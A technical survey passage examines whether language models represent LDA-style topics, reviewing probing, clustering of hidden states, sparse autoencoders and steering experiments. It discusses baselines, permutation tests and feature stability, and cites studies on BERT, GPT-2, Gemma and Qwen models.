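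*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for individual dimensions of the hidden state that respond to recognisable groups of tokens. The average score for Qwen 3.5-4B was 0.801 with trained weights and 0.608 with random weights, and the search found no readable features in the random network.

The topic results hold up fairly well by this standard. The gap was 30 points on WikiText-103, and on APNEWS the trained LSTM explained 62 per cent of the variance, against 13 per cent for the untrained one. Training therefore makes topic information easier for a linear probe to read, which the drug-design experiments could not show. It is less clear why, because random weights remove everything that training provides, including similar vectors for similar words and any tracking of the document's subject. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests finer comparisons, such as randomising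 one block of the network at a time or using partly trained versions. For topics, one could keep GPT-2's trained word vectors and randomise all the layers above them. If the probe still scored close to 88.5 per cent, the trained layers would have contributed little.

### Newer language models

The best-documented topic results come from GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and LSTMs. As measurements of language models, they are now mainly of historical interest, and no one seems to have repeated the experiments directly on a current model. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues repeat their conclusion that, for both synthetic and natural corpora, large language models encode LDA's topic mixtures, meaning that a probe can recover them.

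Newer work tends to build topic models out of language models instead. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) feeds a language model's hidden states into a topic model and trains the topic model to reproduce the language model's predictions over the vocabulary. The paper describes this as distilling implicit predictions about latent concepts into explicit topics. The resulting topics summarise the language model's predictions in a readable form, but they also depend on the topic model's design, which represents each document as a short list of topic proportions. Another design could summarise the same predictions differently. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Bayesian Inference to Uncover the Latent Themes of Large Language Models*, also infer latent topic variables to interpret how a language model generates text.

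Current models would probably score higher than GPT-2 Large. Zheng and colleagues expected as much of transformers in general, since even their LSTMs retained topic information. A score of 95 or 99 per cent would be stronger evidence that the hidden states contain topic information, but it would have the same weaknesses as evidence that a topic is a distinct unit in the model or that the model uses it.

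### From decodable to distinct or used

A successful linear probe for a topic does not show that the model treats that topic as a unit. Suppose that one probe decodes the weather share from a hidden state $h$ as $a \cdot h + b$, and another decodes the sports share as $c \cdot h + d$. Then $(a + c) \cdot h + (b + d)$ gives the combined share of weather and sports, a category with no name. Twenty topics can form 1,048,574 groups that include at least one topic and leave out at least one. If all twenty shares are linearly decodable, so is the total share of each group, with its own direction in the hidden state. The weather direction is one of these, and it stands out only because of the choice of labels.

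Decoding a topic from a network's hidden states doesn't show that the network uses it, because those states can contain information that doesn't affect the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a distinct kind of error in which a study treats a concept's linear decodability as evidence that the network computes it, even though the experiment measured only decodability. Correcting this error requires an intervention rather than more data or a better probe. One such intervention, amnesic probing, erases whatever information about the topic a linear probe can read.

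## Comparing topics with clusters of the target model's own hidden states

Unlike probing, clustering finds groups in the hidden states without using topic labels. A researcher runs a corpus through the target model, groups the hidden states by similarity, and then compares the groups with the topics. If the weather articles end up together, this is better evidence that weather is a distinct unit in the network than a successful probe would be. The advantage is smaller if the researcher accepts a loose match between group and topic, or has many groups to choose from.

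### Measuring a match

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, and weather is the largest LDA topic in 200 of them. A researcher takes one vector per document from the target model and clusters the vectors. One cluster contains 250 documents, including 150 of the 200 weather documents.

| | In the cluster | Outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Other topics | 100 | 9,700 | 9,800 |
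| Total | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

If the cluster had nothing to do with the topic, about 2 per cent of its documents would be about weather, as in the whole corpus. That is 5 documents, so the actual overlap is thirty times what chance predicts. The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap, divides the number of documents in both groups by the number in at least one:

$$J = \frac{150}{200 + 250 - 150} = 0.5.$$

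The cluster's purity is the share of its documents that belong to the topic, here 150/250 or 60 per cent.

Some of the best-known studies of language models count a match only if purity is at least 90 per cent, and this cluster would fail. This rule favours small clusters over large ones. A cluster of 250 documents would need 225 weather documents to pass, but there are only 200, so it would fail even if it contained them all. A cluster of ten hurricane articles would pass with a purity of 100 per cent, although it contains only a twentieth of the weather documents and has a Jaccard index of 0.05.

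Purity and the Jaccard index also disagree when the network divides a topic more finely than LDA does. Suppose the 200 weather documents fall into three clusters that contain no other documents, with 80 on hurricanes, 70 on snowstorms and 50 on droughts. Each cluster has a purity of 100 per cent, but the Jaccard indices are only 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Merging the three gives a perfect match, but if a researcher uses the topic to decide which clusters to merge, the merged cluster is no longer independent of the topic it is compared with. A fairer check is to run hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar groups step by step, and see whether it joins these three clusters to each other before it joins any of them to something else.

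### The best of 1,000 clusters

Researchers usually look for the cluster that best fits a topic, but when there are many clusters, the best one can fit well by chance. Suppose someone randomly divides the 10,000 documents into 1,000 clusters of ten. The average purity for weather is 2 per cent, but there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one cluster contains three or more weather documents, a purity of at least 30 per cent.

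A permutation test measures how good a match chance alone would produce. The researcher keeps the clusters, shuffles the topic labels among the documents, and searches again for the best-matching cluster. If the real match is better than the best match from each of 999 shuffles, its p-value is 1/1,000. With 1,000 clusters of ten, a best purity of 30 per cent would be no evidence, because more than half of the shuffles would do as well. An overlap of 150 documents where chance predicts 5 would easily pass the test. Each shuffle has to repeat the entire search, so a researcher who tried twenty topics and reported the best one must do the same with the shuffled labels.

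Many studies cluster individual words in context, with several occurrences of each word. A shuffle should move all occurrences of a word together, because ten occurrences of *hurricane* in one cluster are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Shuffling them separately makes the shuffled matches too poor, so the real match looks better than it is.

Measuring chance overlap can change the conclusion of a cluster comparison. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) clustered hidden states from English and Mandarin text and measured how far a sentence and its translation fell into the same clusters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.286, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 0.245. They then shuffled the Mandarin sentences 200 times, so that the pairs were no longer translations. Qwen3-32B still scored 0.247 and Qwen3-4B scored 0.196. The smaller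 model therefore exceeded chance by more, 0.049 against 0.039. GPT-2 scored 0.141 on real translations and 0.140 on shuffled pairs, so almost all of its overlap was due to chance.

A permutation test doesn't rule out that a cluster and a topic overlap for some reason other than a shared subject. For example, a cluster of articles that give many distances would overlap with the weather topic more than chance predicts, because *km* is one of that topic's top words. As with probes, an untrained network is a useful baseline. Clusters of its hidden states can be compared with the topics in the same way, and so can clusters of the articles' word counts.

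### Clusters of words in BERT

Much of this research follows the approach of Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. They extracted BERT's hidden states for about 210,000 word occurrences in news sentences and used hierarchical clustering to form 1,000 clusters, which they call latent concepts. They then compared the clusters with existing categories of words, such as plural nouns. A cluster matched a category if at least 90 per cent of its word occurrences belonged to that category.

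In BERT's last layer, 30 per cent of the clusters matched a part of speech and 23 per cent matched a type of casing, such as words with a capital first letter. The next highest match was with semantic tags, at 9.6 per cent. Only 3.9 per cent matched a category in WordNet, a dictionary that organises words by meaning. A cluster can match several classifications at once, so these percentages can't be added together.

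When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine coarser ones, the share of matching clusters rose from 30 to 50 per cent. They conclude that BERT has learned coarser categories than the standard tags. That may be true, but some increase was to be expected, because merging categories can add matches but never remove any. For example, a cluster in which 90 per cent of the words are plural nouns is also at least 90 per cent nouns.

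Three annotators examined 279 clusters and judged 87.1 per cent of them meaningful, many more than the automatic comparison identified. One cluster contained places in Germany. Two others contained decimal numbers, with percentages in one and amounts of money in the other. A standard tagger would label both kinds simply as numbers. The main advantage of clustering over probing is that it can reveal categories nobody thought to test.

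These categories are still very different from LDA's topics, because the clusters group words in context rather than documents. In an article about a hurricane, *September* might fall into a cluster of months, *km* into one of units and *Florida* into one of American states, but none of these clusters is about weather. The same word can also fall into different clusters in different sentences, as *trump* does in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024). That paper clusters sentence vectors together with word vectors, which brings its method somewhat closer to topics.

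A weak match between BERT's word clusters and LDA's topics would therefore be hard to interpret. To compare the two at the level of whole articles, a researcher could average each article's hidden states and cluster the averages. They could also calculate the share of an article's words that falls into each cluster and compare these shares with the article's topic mixture.

### Other models and fine-tuning

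In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis on every layer of seven models. The share of clusters that matched at least one human category ranged from 43.6 per cent for XLNet to 72.4 per cent for XLM-R, a multilingual model. Multilingual models cut words into many small pieces, and a large part of their matches came from clusters of words that share a sequence of letters, so XLM-R's high score does not mean that it organises language more as people do. XLNet had the lowest score but outperforms BERT on a standard set of language tasks.

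Many of the unmatched clusters mixed categories. One combined countries with the related adjectives. Sajjad and colleagues found that combinations of three categories could explain most of the unmatched clusters. Allowing combinations also makes chance matches more likely, so these explanations need a shuffled baseline even more than the single-category matches do. The results held when the researchers changed the number of clusters or used another part of the news corpus.

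Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, can greatly change a model's clusters even when the text stays the same. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) ran the same text through models before and after fine-tuning. They counted a cluster as matching a part of speech only if at least 95 per cent of its words had that label. In the original BERT, at most 23 per cent of a layer's clusters matched. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, the figure rose to nearly 84 per cent. After fine-tuning on judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, it fell below 5 per cent in the last layers, where many clusters now consisted of words from only positive or only negative reviews.

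LDA's topics for these texts are the same whichever version is the target model, so if they matched one version's clusters well, they would match the other's much less well. Durrani and colleagues found less change in the lower layers, so the answer also depends on the layer.

### Word clusters that read like topics

Word clusters and topics can look very similar, even though they group different things. In *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, Thompson and Mimno (2020) clustered the hidden states of words in 1,000 articles from WikiText-103, after removing very rare words and words that occur in more than a quarter of the articles. They used k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres, with 50, 100 and 500 clusters, and compared the results with LDA's topics.

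BERT's clusters were about as coherent as LDA's topics with 50 and 100 clusters, and more coherent with 500, judged by how often their top words occur together in the *New York Times*. Like LDA's topics, they separated *metal* the material from *metal* the music. Every word occurrence belongs to one cluster, so counting an article's words by cluster gives the article a mixture of clusters, much as LDA gives it a mixture of topics. In Supreme Court opinions, these counts showed subjects like patents and firearms becoming more common over time.

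Still, readable clusters can differ from LDA's topics. One LDA topic began *army*, *forces*, *soldiers*, *campaign* and *troops*, while a BERT cluster on a similar subject began *captured*, *defeated*, *attacked*, *capture* and *attack*. To measure this difference, Thompson and Mimno calculated how mixed the parts of speech were among each cluster's top twenty words, where 0 means that all twenty were the same part of speech. The median was 1.11 for LDA, 0.86 for BERT and 0.73 for GPT-2. On product reviews, BERT also produced clusters such as *because*, *due* and *since*, which were spread almost evenly across books, electronics, films and music. Such words help predict the next word but give little information about a document's subject.

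The clusters also depend heavily on the model and the layer. GPT-2's last layer gave poor clusters, but the layer before it gave good ones. RoBERTa's clusters were poor in all three layers tested, and one cluster contained only *game*, *games* and *Game*. Thompson and Mimno could not explain this, since RoBERTa generally outperforms BERT. In the idiom experiment, probes did slightly better on RoBERTa than on BERT, which suggests that topic-related information can be easy to decode from hidden states even when they don't form readable clusters.

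The reverse problem is that k-means returns 500 clusters when set to find 500, even if the points are evenly spread. *Topic Discovery via Latent Space Clustering of Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2022) describes a pretrained model's original space as having no clear cluster structure. Its method trains a new space in which separate clusters gradually emerge. This improves the topics, but the clusters come partly from the extra training, so they are weaker evidence about the original model.

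### Topic structure in embeddings and attention

In *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, Li, Li and Risteski (2023) start from the topics instead and work out where a transformer could store them. They analyse a one-layer transformer that learns to fill in masked words. Its training documents come from a simplified version of LDA in which documents are infinitely long and no two topics share a word. The transformer has word embeddings and attention, which gives each position a weighted mix of information from the other positions.

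They first fix the attention so that it weighs all positions equally, and train only the embeddings. In the best solution, words from the same topic have more similar embeddings, measured by average dot product, than words from different topics. They then fix the embeddings so that all words are equally unlike each other, and train the attention layer. The topic structure then appears in that layer's weights, and words on average attend more to words of their own topic. A researcher who clustered only the embeddings would find topics in the first network but not in the second.

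Even in the first network, the embeddings don't have to form topic clusters. The average within a topic includes each word's product with itself, so the theorem allows a solution in which every word is similar only to itself. In that solution, *storm* is no closer to *hurricane* than to *vote*. It is as good as any other solution in the simplified setting, because an infinitely long document already shows how common each of its words is.

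Real networks place words of the same topic closer together. Li and colleagues fitted LDA with 100 topics to Wikipedia, kept only the most probable words of each topic, and assigned each word to one topic. They divided the average similarity between different words of the same topic by the average similarity between words of different topics, and did the same for attention weights. A ratio of 1 means topic makes no difference.

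| Model | Similarity of embeddings | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| BART | 2.80 | 1.35 |
| ALBERT | 5.64 | 1.33 |
| ELECTRA | 5.98 | 2.14 |
| RoBERTa | 6.44 | 1.40 |
| BERT with random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The comparison with the untrained network shows that the pattern comes from training. But we can't use the ratios to rank the models, because the same difference in similarity can produce very different ratios. Average similarities of 0.46 within topics and 0.38 between them give a ratio of 1.21, while 0.10 and 0.02 give a ratio of 5, although the difference is 0.08 in both cases. This may partly explain why RoBERTa has the highest ratio here but formed poor clusters in Thompson and Mimno's study. Their study also used hidden states from the last layers, whereas these similarities are between fixed input embeddings.

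An average difference in similarity is also a weaker finding than a cluster. Words from the weather topic can be slightly more similar to each other, on average, than to other words and still be scattered among those other words. The result supports the claim that trained networks reflect LDA's topics to some degree, but not that they sort words into those topics.

### One direction, several meanings

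A cluster or direction that makes sense on one corpus may look quite different on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four datasets through BERT and found the ones that most strongly activated particular neurons, which are single numbers in the hidden state. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages were about events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who used only one dataset could have fairly confidently given the neuron the wrong label.

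Annotators who didn't know how the sentences had been chosen agreed on a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, but in only 14 per cent of randomly drawn sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets. Random directions in the hidden states were just as readable, with patterns in 82 per cent of cases. A readable set of examples is therefore poor evidence that the network uses a direction as a unit.

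Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the shape of BERT's space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common. Annotators may also see patterns that aren't there, and some found far more than others. Some directions do have a consistent meaning, however. For 1.9 per cent of the neuron-word pairs tested, the word became steadily more or steadily less common along the neuron's direction in all four datasets, a much higher share than chance would produce.

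Researchers should test a match between a topic and a cluster on a second corpus. Suppose a cluster of BERT's hidden states coincides with LDA's weather topic on Wikipedia. If the researcher assigns passages from novels to the same clusters, the weather cluster should contain passages about storms at sea and snowed-in villages. If it contains passages full of numbers instead, the cluster did not represent weather as such. Fitting new topics and new clusters to the novels would not test this, because a new match could involve a different part of BERT's space.

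### Larger models

Recent work has extended clustering to larger models, though mostly for words. Specht and colleagues analysed nine models, including Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen3 with up to 32 billion parameters. They used UMAP and HDBSCAN, the same algorithms as BERTopic, on 100,000 tokens per model. HDBSCAN placed a median of only 45 per cent of tokens in any cluster. This share fell from about 65 per cent in early layers to about 40 per cent in later ones. K-means would have assigned every token to a cluster.

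A language model labelled 53.2 per cent of the clusters from Qwen3-8B as syntactic and 39.8 per cent as semantic, while in Llama the two kinds were about equally common. In both models, the input token was the best explanation for over 93 per cent of the clusters, and the token the model was about to predict had no clear role. The English text consisted of separate sentences cut off at 128 tokens, so the experiment could reveal little about how these models represent the subject of a long article.

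To compare whole sets of clusters, Specht and colleagues use a version of the Rand index, which is the share of all pairs of items that are together in both groupings or apart in both. This doesn't require matching individual clusters, so split clusters are less of a problem. But the ordinary Rand index can be high for unrelated groups. For example, if the 10,000 documents are divided into weather and other, and separately into the cluster and the rest, the index is 0.97 when the weather group and the cluster share 150 documents. It is still 0.92 when they share only the 5 expected by chance. Such scores are more informative when compared with each other than as absolute values.

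By this measure, Qwen models of different sizes had similar clusters, while those of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were much less similar. LDA topics that closely matched Qwen's clusters would therefore match Llama's less well.

Specht and colleagues also matched individual clusters between two training stages of one model. They chose the best overall pairing but left a cluster unmatched if every available partner was too different. Even so, some of the highest-ranked pairs made no sense, such as "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols". A comparison with topics should likewise allow a topic to have no matching cluster, and someone should read the remaining matches.

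Memory had limited earlier work to small samples, because hierarchical clustering compares every vector with every other. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026), Yu, Garg and colleagues found that it needed 229 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger sets. Their method learns a fixed list of vectors and assigns each hidden state to the nearest one, which took about 2.5 gigabytes for 500,000 tokens. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) uses k-means to cluster the hidden states of models of program code, and matches the clusters to categories of programming syntax.

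Yu and colleagues also tested whether the clusters matter to the output. They removed the direction of a cluster's average vector from the hidden state behind a model's answer and measured the change in the model's confidence. On AG News, where the task is to sort news stories by subject, the average change for a fine-tuned RoBERTa was 0.726 with their clusters, 0.718 with k-means and 0.722 with hierarchical clustering. The three methods did almost equally well, so the test gives little reason to prefer one set of clusters as RoBERTa's own. For Llama-2-7B, which received the task only as a prompt, the changes were between 0.010 and 0.028. The average vectors of different clusters may also be similar, so removing one's direction could affect more than the concept that cluster represents.

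Whole documents have received less attention than words. *LLM as Attention-Informed NTM and Topic Modeling as long-input Generation* (2025) notes that language models can assign topics to documents, but that it is not yet clear how they internally represent the link between documents and topics. A direct test could take one vector per article from a current model, cluster these vectors, and match the clusters to the LDA topics that recur across seeds.

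## Sparse autoencoders as topic models of a network's hidden states

K-means puts each hidden state in only one cluster, although a single hidden state in a language model may have to record the subject, the tense and the likely next word. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that instead rewrites the hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, together with its strength on each input, is a feature. LDA similarly describes an article as a mixture of a few topics from a larger set. Researchers have begun to build topic models out of SAEs. The topics in these models come from a network's hidden states, so they seem to avoid the main weakness of topics computed from word counts.

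### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a hidden state $h$ into a list $z$ of feature strengths, and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

In the simplest version, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions, which usually have length one. An SAE for the smallest GPT-2 may have 16,384 features for a hidden state of 768 numbers, so there are countless ways to rebuild the same hidden state. Training chooses among them by minimising

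$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

over many hidden states. The first term measures what the reconstruction misses. The second, called an L1 penalty, charges $\lambda$ for each unit of strength, so the SAE leaves most features at zero. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths.

The penalty also affects which features the SAE learns. Suppose a hidden state lies 3 units along a "storm" direction and 4 units along a "Florida" direction at right angles to it. Rebuilding it from those two features incurs a penalty of $7\lambda$. With one feature that points in the combined direction, the penalty is only $5\lambda$, because $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. If storms in Florida are common in the training text, the penalty favors learning the combination as a single feature, even if the network handles storms and Florida separately.

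Features come without names, so researchers usually collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model to describe what those passages have in common.

### A topic model that leads to the same loss

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that the resemblance to LDA is mathematical. They start from a continuous version of LDA, which produces a vector for each document instead of a list of words:

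1. Draw the document's topic mixture $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Draw the number of contributions to the document from a Poisson distribution with mean $\rho$.
3. For each contribution, draw a topic from $\theta$, then a direction close to that topic's own direction $\mu_k$, and then a strength from a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha_0$ and rate $\beta$.
4. Add up all the contributions and some Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

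The contributions correspond to words in LDA. Girrbach and Akata make three assumptions to get from this model to an SAE. First, each document has a huge number of tiny contributions, so that $\rho$ grows and $\alpha_0$ shrinks while their product approaches a constant $\kappa$. Second, all contributions from a topic point in exactly the same direction. Third, the total strengths of the topics are independent given the mixture.

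Under these assumptions, the contributions from topic $k$ add up to a total $S_k$ that follows a gamma distribution with shape $\kappa\theta_k$. The sum of all the totals, $s$, follows a gamma distribution with shape $\kappa$. The realised shares $S_k/s$ follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\kappa\theta_k$, and they come close to $\theta_k$ when $\kappa$ is large. The document's vector is then approximately

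$$h = s\,W\theta + \varepsilon = Wa + \varepsilon, \qquad a = s\,\theta,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the topic directions. This is an SAE's decoder, with $a$ as the feature strengths. The most probable values of $s$ and $\theta$ for a given $h$ are those that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|h - Wa\|^2 + \beta s + (1 - \kappa)\log s + \sum_k (1 - \alpha_k)\log\theta_k.$$

Setting $\kappa$ and every $\alpha_k$ to 1 removes the last two terms. Since the mixture sums to one, $s$ equals $\sum_k a_k$, and the remaining terms are the reconstruction error and an L1 penalty. A similar argument for TopK SAEs replaces the first assumption with a fixed number of active topics and treats the encoder as an approximation to a search that would take too long to do exactly.

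A weak point in the derivation is that $\kappa$ must be large for the realised shares to match the mixture, but the final step sets $\kappa = 1$. With $\kappa = 1$, a document whose mixture is half weather and half politics would have a realised weather share below 0.1 or above 0.9 about 41 per cent of the time. Assuming $h = sW\theta + \varepsilon$ from the start would avoid this problem but lose the link to many small, word-like contributions.

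The same loss follows from models without topics. If every feature strength is drawn independently from an exponential distribution with rate $\beta$, the negative log probability of the strengths is $\beta\sum_k a_k$ plus a constant. So training an SAE can be read as fitting a topic model, but the derivation doesn't show that the features are themes.

### Thematic components or directions for steering?

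Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAE features are thematic components, not directions for steering (changing a model's output by adding a direction to its hidden states). This is an interpretation, because their model describes how a vector arises but not how later layers respond to it. Each topic in their model is also a direction, and strengthening a topic moves the vector along that direction, as steering does. Girrbach and Akata cite other researchers' failures to steer with SAEs but report no steering experiment of their own.

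Girrbach and Akata's experiments use document embeddings, in which an encoder represents each text or image as one vector. A large part of the information in such a vector is about the document's subject, though they note that it also reflects sentiment, length and style. A language model has a hidden state for every token, and many of the features in these states concern grammar, punctuation or the next word. Features that look thematic in document embeddings are therefore weak evidence about a language model's features.

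The method works well for finding topics. It learns a distribution over words for each SAE feature, then merges similar features into as many topics as the user wants. Girrbach and Akata compared it with eight neural topic models, but not with LDA or BERTopic, on five text collections, using a language model as judge. With 50 topics, the judge identified the word that did not belong in a topic 54.3 per cent of the time, compared with 44.6 per cent for the best rival and 16.7 per cent for guessing. In a separate test, the judge rated only 38.3 per cent of a document's active topics as relevant to it, compared with 29.0 per cent for the best rival.

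### Topics made of a language model's features

*Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) applies topic models to the features of a language model, Gemma 2 9B. Its "mechanistic" topic models count features instead of words. A feature is counted at a token if its strength there exceeds the 80th percentile of its usual strengths. If a storm feature passes this threshold at 40 of an article's 500 tokens, its count for that article is 40.

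The simplest version, mLDA, runs ordinary LDA on these counts, so each topic is a distribution over features. Two other versions adapt BERTopic and a neural topic model called ETM. Descriptions of a topic's strongest features replace the usual word list. This helps with texts whose words don't name their subject. For example, Benjamin Zephaniah's poem "The British" describes multicultural Britain as a recipe, and mLDA's top three topics for it concern ethnicity and cultural identity, food and drink, and identity and social justice.

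Zheng and colleagues evaluated the models by having GPT-4.1 read a document and choose which of two models' topics described it better. They turned these choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, with an average of 1500.

| Corpus | LDA | mLDA |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 1588 | 1628 |
| Congressional bills | 1757 | 1604 |
| Wikipedia articles | 1571 | 1591 |
| Reddit comments | 1453 | 1740 |
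| Poems | 1573 | 1662 |

On the usual Elo scale, the gap for Reddit comments means mLDA would win about 84 per cent of comparisons. LDA's lead on the bills came from the form of the topic descriptions, since it disappeared when a language model first summarised each topic in a sentence (1599 to 1600).

They also measured how closely mLDA's topics matched LDA's, by correlating the topics' shares across documents. On the bills and the Wikipedia articles, over 70 per cent of mLDA's topics had a correlation of at least 0.5 with an LDA topic. On the Reddit comments and poems, nearly all fell below 0.5 and many below 0.2. So topics computed from words can resemble those computed from Gemma's features on one corpus and differ greatly on another. The choice of layer may explain part of this difference, because the researchers took features from layer 39 of Gemma for the first two corpora and from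 layer 10 for the comments and poems. They chose the earlier layer because the later one's features were only broadly related to poetry.

### Steering with topics

To steer Gemma towards a topic, Zheng and colleagues add up the directions of the topic's features, weighted by their importance in the topic, and scale the sum to a unit vector $v$. They then set the hidden state's component along $v$ to a fixed value $\lambda$ at every layer and token.

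Gemma then continued a neutral prompt with and without steering, and GPT-4o mini picked the continuation that best fitted the topic. For mLDA's topics, it picked a steered one in 85.8 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on the corpus. If steering had no effect, the figure would be about 50 per cent.

Strong steering made the text less natural. Zheng and colleagues measured this by the text's perplexity under the unsteered model. Perplexity was about 6.2 without steering, 6.3 to 6.5 at $\lambda = 10$, and 15.5 to 20.6 at $\lambda = 50$. They describe the values as close to the baseline, but this is true only of weak steering, which may not be enough to change the subject. In their example of a sports topic from Wikipedia, the text was about local customs at $\lambda = 10$ and Covid-19 at $\lambda = 20$. Basketball first appeared at $\lambda = 30$, where the average perplexity for that corpus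 was 8.8.

These results are evidence against the claim that SAE features are unsuitable for steering. They are compatible with Girrbach and Akata's weaker claim that single features are poor controls. Vectors built from all of a topic's features separated documents on the topic from other documents better than vectors built from its top one, five or ten features.

Successful steering shows that pushing Gemma's hidden states along $v$ changes its output, but not that Gemma relies on this direction when it processes ordinary text. A strong push at every layer may produce hidden states that no ordinary text would. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives better evidence of reliance because it only removes what is already there along $v$. This made documents about the topic less probable relative to others, so Gemma's predictions for those documents depend partly on information along $v$. But $v$ combines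 many features, and removing it can't show whether Gemma uses them together as one topic or uses a few of them separately.

### What these topics owe to the corpus

Topics built from feature counts at least describe the model whose concepts are in question. Anyone with the SAE can compute an mLDA topic's share from Gemma's hidden states, so the topic is decodable by construction. But it may not be a distinct unit in Gemma, because mLDA takes only its vocabulary of features from Gemma and groups them by how often they occur in the same documents.

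Suppose Gemma has one feature for storms and another for insurance claims, and no later layer combines them. If Wikipedia's hurricane articles regularly mention insured losses, mLDA may still put both features into one topic. On a corpus of legal contracts, it would probably group the insurance feature with features for liability and damages instead. Gemma would be the same in both cases, so the grouping is a pattern in the corpus, just as it is when LDA groups words.

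What the researchers count as a topic also matters. Before fitting, Zheng and colleagues removed features whose descriptions concerned grammar, formatting, programming, mathematics or common function words, and features that were active too often. This left about 8,600 of roughly 16,000 features, and the topic models did poorly without the filter. The filter makes sense for describing documents, but it discards features that a next-word predictor may use constantly.

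The features an SAE finds in Gemma may also differ from the units Gemma itself uses, because SAE training favors features that reconstruct the hidden state with only a few active at a time, whether or not Gemma's output depends on them.

### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE simply revealed the network's own units, a second SAE trained on the same hidden states should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same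 partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

Only 42 per cent of the features were shared, and for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B only 30 per cent were. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict well where the feature would be active. The most similar feature in another SAE responded to fragments of words. Someone who trained only that second SAE would have no reason to suspect that the first feature existed.

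Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the space of hidden states but does not give a complete list of the features a model really uses. They also find that SAEs with an L1 penalty agree with each other more than TopK SAEs do, and that agreement falls as the number of features grows.

The best reply so far comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, who trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 per cent. They found that 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent unstable. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features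 also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11.3 per cent of those for stable features.

The unstable features were concentrated in a part of the space that stayed nearly the same from run to run, although each SAE divided it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in all directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they found in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs. Topic models have the same difficulty when two different sets of topics fit the same documents equally well. A plane within GPT-2's hidden states may therefore be a real part of the network even if no particular axis in it is.

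Longer training doesn't remove the problem, since the unstable share in the main GPT-2 experiment levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens. An SAE with an L1 penalty had only 0.3 per cent unstable features, but it explained 83 per cent of the variation in the hidden states, compared with 89 per cent for the main TopK version. Stability also depends heavily on how many features are active at a time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active and 56 per cent with 128, but almost none with 256.

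Stability is at least partly predictable from a single run. In the same experiments, six statistics from one SAE ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for activation frequency alone. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes changing the training to improve stability. An SAE that performs well still needs a stability check, because functional behaviour does not guarantee that features are reproducible, as the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts it.

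The sensible approach for a mechanistic topic model is to train several SAEs and keep the features that recur, as one would keep LDA topics that recur across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from these recurring features and lost almost no reconstruction accuracy.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

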